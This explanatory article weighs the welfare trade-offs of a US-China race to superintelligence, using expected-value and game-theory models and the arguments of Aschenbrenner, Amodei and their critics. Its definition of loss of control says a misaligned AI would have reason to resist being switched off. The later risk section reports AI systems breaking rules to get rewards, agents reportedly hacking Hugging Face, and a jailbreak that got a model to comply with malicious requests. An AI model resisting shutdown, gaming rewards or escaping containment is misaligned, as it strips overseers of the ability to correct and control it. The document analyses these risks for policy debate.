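# Welfare trade-offs of an AI race between great powers

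## The choice between winning a race and avoiding one

An AI race between great powers is a competition in which each state speeds up its work on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because it fears that the other will get there first. In practice, the literature is about the United States and China. A government can race, cede (give up the race while the other state continues), or seek mutual restraint through a treaty or looser understanding under which both slow down. All three options are risky. Racing may end in war or in AI that nobody can correct, a rival left to run alone may also lose control of its systems, and an agreement may collapse because one side cheats. Under each option, either a democracy or an authoritarian state could end up shaping the future. Those who want the United States to race tend to give most weight to who shapes the future, while their critics tend to give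 most weight to the risk of catastrophe.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a bomb is only a weapon. They do accept that an AI race could include an arms race in military uses.

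### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. They treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now, though they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AI that does AI research well could build a better successor, which would do the research faster still, and so on. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas don't change much until they have gone through procurement and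 production.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals and dictate terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he tied it to "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in such a lead expect it to arise. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and even a small lead keeps widening. The leader would then use its systems to develop missile defences that can blunt nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that can disable it before launch, and huge drone swarms. After that, it could easily disarm the others and close their AI programmes by force or by threat.

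Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and nobody can correct them any longer. Training rewards a system for what it does, as Rendall and colleagues explain, while its reasons stay largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. A very capable system with the wrong goal might harm people without malice, by using up resources they need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, since it could not achieve its goal once it was off.

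Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion largely by these two ideas. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect whoever develops advanced AI first to gain a decisive advantage. Holders of the extinction doctrine agree about the technology's speed and power but doubt that its makers will be able to control it. A looser group, labeled replacement, expects AI to take over much human work without giving any state dominance over the others or wiping anyone out. Much of the disagreement over racing therefore depends on the technical question of whether the builder of a superintelligence will control it.

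Lock-in means that a political order or set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. Past tyrannies have ended through revolt, defeat or the tyrant's death. A state with a permanent lead in AI might stop any of these from ending its rule, which is why people on both sides of the dispute treat the stakes as larger than those of an ordinary war.

Expected value is the usual tool for comparing risky options. One gives each outcome a score, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a future led by one's own side scores 100, a future led by the rival 60, and catastrophe 0:

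- Race, with a 50% chance of leading, 30% of the rival leading and 20% of catastrophe: 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 68.
- Cede, with a 95% chance of the rival leading and 5% of catastrophe: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 57.

Racing comes out ahead when the rival's future is scored at 60, but if that score rises to 90, ceding wins by 85.5 to 77 with the same probabilities. A person's view of how bad the rival's lead would be can therefore be enough to determine whether racing or ceding looks better.

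### Two ways to model the rival

The calculation above wrongly treats the rival's conduct as fixed. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense security dilemma over AI, because the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world gives every other state a reason to hurry.

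Game theory has two simple models of such a contest, and the right remedy depends on which one applies. Both tables list A's score before B's, and the scores are again invented. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race between them.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
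| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Promises do little to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking them. An agreement would need inspections, and penalties large enough to make holding back the better choice.

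In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other is not.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With the 3s and 4s swapped, A gains nothing by racing against a restrained B. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so with these scores restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Reassurance and good intelligence can raise each side's confidence in the other enough to prevent a race, and alarming talk can lower it enough to start one.

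Which table fits depends on what a state would get by racing alone. If it would gain a decisive advantage that it could control, racing alone is its best outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma fits. If it would run a serious risk of losing control even without a competitor, racing alone is worse for it than shared restraint, and the other table fits. In an analysis of the race argument for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes a critic who describes a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. If that is right, neither table applies, and a state that understood its position would hold back whatever its rival did.

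### Four claims inside the case for racing

Calls to race usually arrive as one argument: the first state with sufficiently powerful AI will decide the future, so the United States must be first. Mateusz takes this apart into four claims and remarks that people usually debate only the last, with the others as silent background:

1. AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
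2. It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to be the one that holds it.
3. The United States can get there from the present situation, soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Racing is its best way to make its values prevail, even after rivals react.

Such an advantage is possible in principle, but a government would still need to know what it would take to gain it, and Mateusz doubts that the race is winnable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but did not get the political outcomes it wanted, and its lead over China is much smaller. He also cites the Sentinelese, a small people with stone-age tools on an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with far better technology.

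These examples are only partly convincing. American forces toppled the Iraqi government within weeks, but the attempt to build a durable order afterwards failed. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against the hope that a victor can impose its values on a beaten rival than against the hope that it can disarm one. Mateusz concedes that industrial states had little to gain by pressing the matter with the islanders. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, objects more directly that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

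Whether racing is the best course depends partly on how other countries would react. China might sabotage an American project or launch its own, and in an extreme case it might strike before the project succeeded. Advocates of racing commonly reply that China will race whatever Washington does. If so, mutual restraint is impossible and the United States can only race or cede the lead, so the case for racing depends heavily on an empirical claim about Chinese intentions. Showing that the United States would finish ahead of China is not enough to justify racing, because a race can leave both countries worse off than before.

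Doubts about whether either side can win the race do not make it less dangerous. Mateusz points out that an AI system might be able to wreck or destabilise a civilisation without reliably shifting the balance of power in its owner's favour. Two rivals who raced because they wrongly believed AI would give the winner a decisive advantage could end up in something like the nuclear standoff, where they have more powerful weapons but are no safer than before.

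### National interest and impartial welfare

Whether an American lead would be good depends partly on whose welfare counts. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House appealed to the national interest, promising that victory would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". An impartial judge would give equal weight to the well-being of everyone affected, wherever they live, and on most views would also count future generations and perhaps animals. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing tend to ask how American values can dominate the future. They either assume that those values are best for other countries or do not raise the question.

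The two standards can come apart by simple arithmetic. Suppose that an American victory made 340 million Americans better off by 10 points each and the other 7.9 billion people worse off by 1 point each. The country would gain 3.4 billion points and the world as a whole would lose 4.5 billion. (With other numbers the world gains as well; advocates who speak of sharing the benefits with allies and poorer countries have such numbers in mind.)

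Risk widens the gap between national interest and global welfare. The winner of the race gets the first rewards, but a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI would harm people everywhere, most of whom had no say in taking the risk. A government that counts only its own citizens ignores most of the lives at stake. It might reasonably accept a small chance of global catastrophe in exchange for a large national gain, even though someone who weighed everyone's welfare equally could reasonably refuse.

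Unlike the national version of the argument, the impartial version depends on the welfare difference, which is how much better people and other beings whose welfare counts would fare if one political system led rather than the other. Someone who strongly prefers democracy could think this difference is small compared with the loss of everything, or large enough to justify real danger.

### From the Cold War to the AI race

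The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the same comparison, since it implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that this reasoning could return and lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. An early attempt at restraint failed when the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American offer to place atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the offer as an attempt to cement American dominance.

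In AI, the idea of a race for mastery, as distinct from ordinary commercial rivalry, became prominent only in 2024. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, officially recommended such a race. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members voted to approve, was a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for a defence rating that would give the project national priority. Its definition of AGI included surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had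 offered no evidence of a Chinese plan to seek decisive advantage through AGI. Mateusz adds that an American crash programme might provoke the race it was meant to answer, which would be the bad outcome of the trust dilemma.

The Trump administration's Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the space race. The plan's introduction names no rival, but a later heading promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford 2025) described the race as one with China. According to the plan, the winner would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is a more modest case for racing than the prospect of a decisive advantage. To win, the administration proposed to dismantle regulation it considered unnecessary. Rendall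 and colleagues accuse it of showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the aims its makers intended. That is a little harsh, since the plan also lists investment in the control and robustness of AI systems and government testing of advanced models for security risks.

By September 2026, prominent figures in technology and politics were publicly calling for a slower pace or stricter rules. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers pace their most advanced work. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council wrote in *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. At that meeting, they agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence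 Dialogue", while Beijing called them an AI dialogue. As ChinaTechNews explained in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title does not show that the two governments agreed to discuss superintelligence in the technical sense.

The race has continued despite the talks. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a middle course in which the two countries would swap methods for testing advanced models before release and go on competing for supremacy, The Straits Times reported in *US and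 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

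## The case that a democratic lead is worth racing for

The fullest arguments for racing come from people who also think AI could destroy the country that wins. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Free World Must Prevail* in June 2024 as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei made a related case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace* and has developed it in several essays since. Both argue that very powerful AI may bring lasting dominance and that an authoritarian winner could make its rule permanent. Aschenbrenner adds that democracies are better at correcting their own mistakes, that a large lead would give them time for safety work, and that a clear enough lead might persuade China to make a deal instead of fighting.

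The American government reaches the same conclusion by a simpler argument. President Trump's version, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's Action Plan appealed mainly to prosperity and security at home. Some military writing is closer to Aschenbrenner's argument. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article published by Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the race and to avert the dangers any winner would still face.

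### How a lead could become permanent

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence that a technological lead can bring military dominance is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and at least equal to the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

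But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even those, through missile defences, drone swarms and sensors good enough to find the quietest submarines. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), thinks nuclear deterrence may hold but considers the stakes too high to rely on it. He adds that a state might take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, so there might never be a clear moment to make a nuclear threat.

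A lead would also have to last. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei writes that if China does not obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful systems for a while, and compounding progress might make that lead durable. If China does obtain the chips, both sides will have such systems, which on this view would be unsafe for the United States. Amodei does not expect that balance to be stable, because Beijing could direct more talent and money into military uses and has a large industrial base to draw on.

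AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither country is likely to keep a lead big enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. Even Anthropic, Amodei's company, has moved some way from the idea of a final victory. Its *2028* (2026) warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's and justifies less risk, because a country that falls behind in a continuing contest may still recover.

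Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also differ on how hard China will be to beat. Aschenbrenner feared in 2024 that China would build power stations faster than the United States and steal key methods from poorly guarded American companies. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead and thought the gap could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cited an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast of a longer lead depends on Washington closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

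The claim that AI could make a dictatorship permanent starts from the fact that past dictators needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and generals sometimes remove a ruler. Aschenbrenner imagines that a ruler with millions of obedient robot police, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty, would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. Such a ruler would not need to conquer the world. Amodei worries about a future like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers hold each other in check while each represses its own people, who have no AI of their own to resist with.

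Neither writer fully trusts democratic governments. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants institutions that let people experiment, compete and correct errors. This is a better argument than the one politicians often make. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator whom AI Frontiers quotes, wanted to "make sure that American values are the values of the world", but a winner who did that would end the experimentation Aschenbrenner wants to protect. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist imposing a grand plan. Amodei would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and would require more than a handful of people to agree before anyone could use an army of drones. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if such limits survive the race, and critics of the United States doubt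 that they will.

### Why a fairly good future could still be a great loss

Some utilitarians, who judge a future only by how well the beings in it fare, expect less misery from a Chinese victory than Aschenbrenner does but still want the United States to lead. They imagine a future in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) controls superintelligence and eventually the settlement of space, with trillions of inhabitants, some of whom might be digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers).

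Life in that future might be better than the CCP's record suggests. The persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would affect a tiny share of people because nearly everyone would be Han Chinese, though the minorities might be so small because the state had forcibly assimilated them. Political repression might also ease. Rulers police speech because they fear losing power, so a government that nobody could overthrow might tolerate complaints and use its drones only to stop violence. Central planning has usually failed because planners could not gather and process enough information. A superintelligence might do that well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, which caused mass famine in China around 1960.

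There are good reasons to doubt that the average person would live fairly well under the CCP. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control once they felt secure, and free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything. The future economy might also be too complicated for even a superintelligence to plan. But even if the average person did live fairly well, the utilitarian case for an American lead is that this outcome would still fall far short of what was possible.

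The case for a democratic lead rests mainly on moral progress. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. If that process is unfinished, the best future may rest on moral ideas that seem strange today. An open society with many competing views is more likely to find them than a handful of party leaders with an official doctrine. Even if there are no moral truths to discover, a wider and freer discussion may still produce a future that more people would endorse on reflection. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's heritage and has become a liberal democracy, which suggests that the problem is the political system and not Chinese culture.

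A modest loss of welfare per person becomes enormous when enough people live in the future. Suppose a trillion people will, and each would have a life worth 60 points under the CCP but 90 in a society that had kept learning. Nobody would be badly off under the CCP, but the total loss would be 30 trillion points. The 8.2 billion people alive today, at 60 points each, have about 490 billion points between them, so the loss would be roughly 60 times their combined welfare.

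This changes the comparison between racing and ceding. Under the same invented probabilities as before, racing gives a 50% chance of an American lead, 30% of a Chinese one and 20% of catastrophe, while ceding gives a 95% chance of a Chinese lead and 5% of catastrophe. Suppose the best possible future scores 100, a merely good one 10 and catastrophe 0. Suppose also that a Chinese lead always produces a merely good future, while an American lead produces the best one with probability *p* and a merely good one otherwise.

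- Race: 0.5 × (100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)) + 0.3 × 10 = 8 + 45*p*.
- Cede: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

Racing is better whenever *p* is above about 3%, even though it makes catastrophe four times as likely. But if a Chinese lead had the same chance of producing the best future, ceding the lead would be better at every value of *p*, because it would carry less risk and give up nothing. The case for racing therefore depends on whether democracies are more likely to reach the best outcomes.

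There is little evidence that most moral progress began in the West and spread from there. Western countries also developed factory farming, and their religious tradition has long included the idea that wicked people deserve to suffer forever. Utilitarians who judge the West to be more morally inventive tend to be thinking of their own schools of thought. America might also become much less pluralist after superintelligence than it is now.

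A second utilitarian reason is that the transition to advanced AI may be safer if the United States leads. Western researchers have done most of the work on keeping advanced AI under control, so China might put less effort into it if it led. The United States also has a better chance of a lead long enough to let it slow down, because it is already ahead. If China overtook it, the margin would probably be narrow and both sides would be hurrying. However, a Chinese project under central state control might suffer less from competition among domestic companies.

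### Buying time for safety

Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion. The leading country might then need to pause development for six months, or move much of its computing power from building stronger systems to alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the aims its makers intend. A six-month pause would leave the United States 18 months ahead if it had a two-year lead, but four months behind if its lead were only two months. Aschenbrenner thinks that with the shorter lead it would almost certainly not pause.

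Aschenbrenner dismisses the idea of agreeing with China to slow down together, calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that the arms agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that cheated could win outright, and each side would have to assume that the other was tempted to cheat. Amodei is also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he sees some chance of joint limits on its use for biological weapons, which dictators fear too.

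Anthropic argues that a close contest makes companies release products without proper checks and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that China's developers are less careful to begin with. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A US government testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

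The figures count in favour of American developers, but they concern safeguards against misuse. They are little evidence of whether either country could control a superintelligence, and no evidence of whether an American company with a two-year lead would pause development to use that lead.

There are reasons to expect that a leading country would not use its lead to make AI safer. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, as Aschenbrenner believes, the leader has a strong incentive not to give up any of them for caution. It could also use the time to build missile defences and drones instead of doing alignment research. Companies within the leading country also compete with each other. An American developer two years ahead of China might be only weeks ahead of another American developer, and would feel much the same pressure as in a close race with China.

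Binding rules at home are the best reply to this objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. He wants the government to be able to block models that fail, and would accept stricter measures if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Such rules would bind every American developer, so none would fall behind another by obeying them.

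That would help, but an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company before it released anything, so the power to block a release may come too late. The rules would also need a willing government. The Trump administration at first treated much regulation as an obstacle to winning, though Amodei credits it with an executive order that took a small step toward more oversight. For now, whether a lead is used for safety depends largely on the good intentions of whoever holds it.

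### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. In Gwern's scenario, the Chinese leadership sees the American success, realises its mistake and starts a crash programme. China now knows that AGI is possible and can copy or steal much of the method. Unless the United States acts during its year of supremacy, the two countries end up level again, and the race has achieved little.

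The options Gwern lists are all unattractive. The United States could sabotage Chinese AI projects with mass hacking, or seek the United Nations' approval to ban them and bomb those that continued, but both risk war. It could share its AGI with China to gain goodwill, but that would give away the lead. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth, but then the lead would run out. In his view, asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan if the government is unwilling to carry out the only ideas that would work.

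Gwern compares this with the Manhattan Project. American scientists set out to beat Hitler to the atomic bomb, but the project continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. Once the United States had the bomb, other countries wanted one too, above all the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. That might have preserved the American monopoly, but no government was going to do it. Gwern suspects that today's advocates of racing for AI are heading for the same position, with a temporary lead and no acceptable way to make it last.

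Amodei replies that the lead may not be temporary. In an intelligence explosion, China's crash programme would be trying to catch a leader whose own progress was accelerating. This answers the challenge only if the acceleration is strong enough, and Amodei says it is unclear whether a world with one leading side would last.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He expects China to agree because it will know that it cannot win, and thinks an early offer would prevent a desperate attack on American projects. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful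 nuclear technology and they accepted limits on weapons.

This plan depends most on persuading America's main rivals to hold back, and that is where the nuclear precedent is weakest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restrained many countries that had no bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested its first in 1949 and China in 1964, and the treaty accepted both as nuclear powers.

A clear lead might deter war, because a country that is sure to lose has little reason to fight. But before the bargain, while the outcome is still in doubt, the country behind may think it has one last chance and be tempted to start a preventive war. Aschenbrenner hopes the lead will eventually bring peace, but he expects strong incentives to disable an enemy's AI data centres before its lead becomes permanent.

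Amodei proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips, build military superiority and share the benefits of AI with any country that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would become isolated until they too were better off giving up the contest. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Keeping chips from China is central to the plan, and he likens selling China chips to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that an American firm made the casings.

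Under either plan, China would have to trust a promise that it could not enforce. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break its word later, and China would have given up its best means of resisting when it accepted limits on its own AI. If the American lead were smaller, China could protect itself better, but it would also have more reason to keep racing.

The two plans also offer China very different terms. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference gives the CCP a reason to sign, but it would leave the party free to use AI against its own population, and much of the case for racing rests on how terrible and permanent that kind of rule could be. Amodei wants the coalition to limit such abuses and to help democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. In his 2024 essay, he also hopes that AI tools censors cannot block will help dissidents bring down repressive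 governments. Ordinary Chinese people might gain a great deal from this, but the CCP's leaders would decide whether to accept, and they would have good reason to see the offer as a plan to remove them.

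## The case that racing does more harm than losing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept most of his premises. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a race under those conditions would be extremely dangerous even for the leading state. A rival that expects to be overpowered has a reason to attack first, and a system powerful enough to defeat every army could also overpower the state that built it.

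### How the race defeats its own purpose

Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and overcame nuclear deterrence. If military power grew gradually, other states could build similar systems in time, or could see what was coming and intervene. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Advocates of racing need this assumption too, because China would have no reason to race if it did not see the stakes.

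But if China did see the stakes, it would regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would limit its response to avoid a full nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because players in a game don't put their own cities at risk.

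On their account, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean. In that case there is no rival to beat.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and Soviet spies got secrets out of even the Manhattan Project.
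- China thinks its own chance of winning is good enough that it need not attack. The race would then be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety, and Aschenbrenner's plan depends on having that time.

Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also think people are more likely to lose control of it, though they don't estimate how likely. A leap big enough to overtake every other army and AI system would probably come from AI that was rapidly improving AI. Methods that controlled one generation of systems might fail on a much stronger one, and engineers would have little time to find new methods. Losing control would also do more harm, since nobody could stop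 such a system. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who controlled it might be able to overthrow democracy at home.

This is a good argument against people who are confident that AI will bring dominance but don't worry much about war or losing control of AI. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who takes both dangers seriously and still thinks losing would be worse. To answer him, Katzke and Futerman have to show that a truce is possible.

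### Why a truce might hold

They concede that a government might knowingly put human survival at risk. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, but it would hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

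When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman appeal to governments' self-interest rather than to this kind of selflessness. They argue that both countries would prefer mutual restraint for selfish reasons, which makes the contest a trust dilemma.

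In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is again the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. A government could therefore think its rival will probably race and still prefer to hold back.

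This result depends on the low score for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, restraint would be better only when *p* was above one half. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing is as much worse than restraint as Katzke and Futerman think, inspections do not have to be perfect. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to check a treaty also see other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would largely avoid this problem, because satellites can spot the largest data centres and no economy depends on superintelligence yet. They may underestimate how hard it would be to tell a forbidden project from ordinary AI development, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their advanced models commercially. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could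 train superintelligence with much less computing power or spread the work over many sites.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also think the United States would run three risks by racing. One is that it might lose, because at most one country can win and American talk of a race may push China to compete harder.

The second risk is war. Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack deliberately. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much.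 Rendall and colleagues also worry about a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

War could also start by mistake. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but cannot easily measure a rival's AI, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. A state falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

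Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst of the three. A race would leave less time for alignment research, draw staff and money away from it, and make governments more secretive. Even if most developers were careful, the least careful one might decide the outcome. Some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek. Rendall and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. The incident shows that developers can fail to contain their systems, though it is weak evidence about how often a superintelligence would turn against them.

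Some people who make this case think rivals could reduce the danger by sharing safety methods, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want an accidental Soviet launch. A country that learns how to control advanced AI has the same reason to tell its rivals how.

### Whether winning would bring dominance

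Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to reach AGI would gain power over everyone else. Progress may be more continuous than advocates of racing often imagine, with no single threshold that confers such power. A country at AI capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a large lead.

Such a lead may be hard to get. Followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means being able to keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that couldn't steal the technology might sabotage it. An intelligence explosion could still create a large lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and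 if control were lost, no country would hold the advantage.

They use a series of invented scores to show how each part of their case changes the choice facing one state.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
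| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that in the third row racing no longer beats restraint in every case. But it is still better if the rival races and never worse, so a cautious state would still race. Their case therefore depends on the last row, where cooperation makes mutual restraint worth more than racing alone. Taken literally, restraint is the better choice on those scores if the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back.

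Aschenbrenner's position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Some critics doubt that even a large military lead would let the United States set the rules for other countries. America had no equal after the Soviet Union collapsed, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Its influence also depended on trade, alliances and institutions that other countries accepted, and an attempt to dominate through AI could drive some of those countries toward China. The comparison is imperfect because the United States could not have safely disarmed Russia in the 1990s, while a state with a decisive advantage could disarm any country, though it would still have to be willing to use or threaten force.

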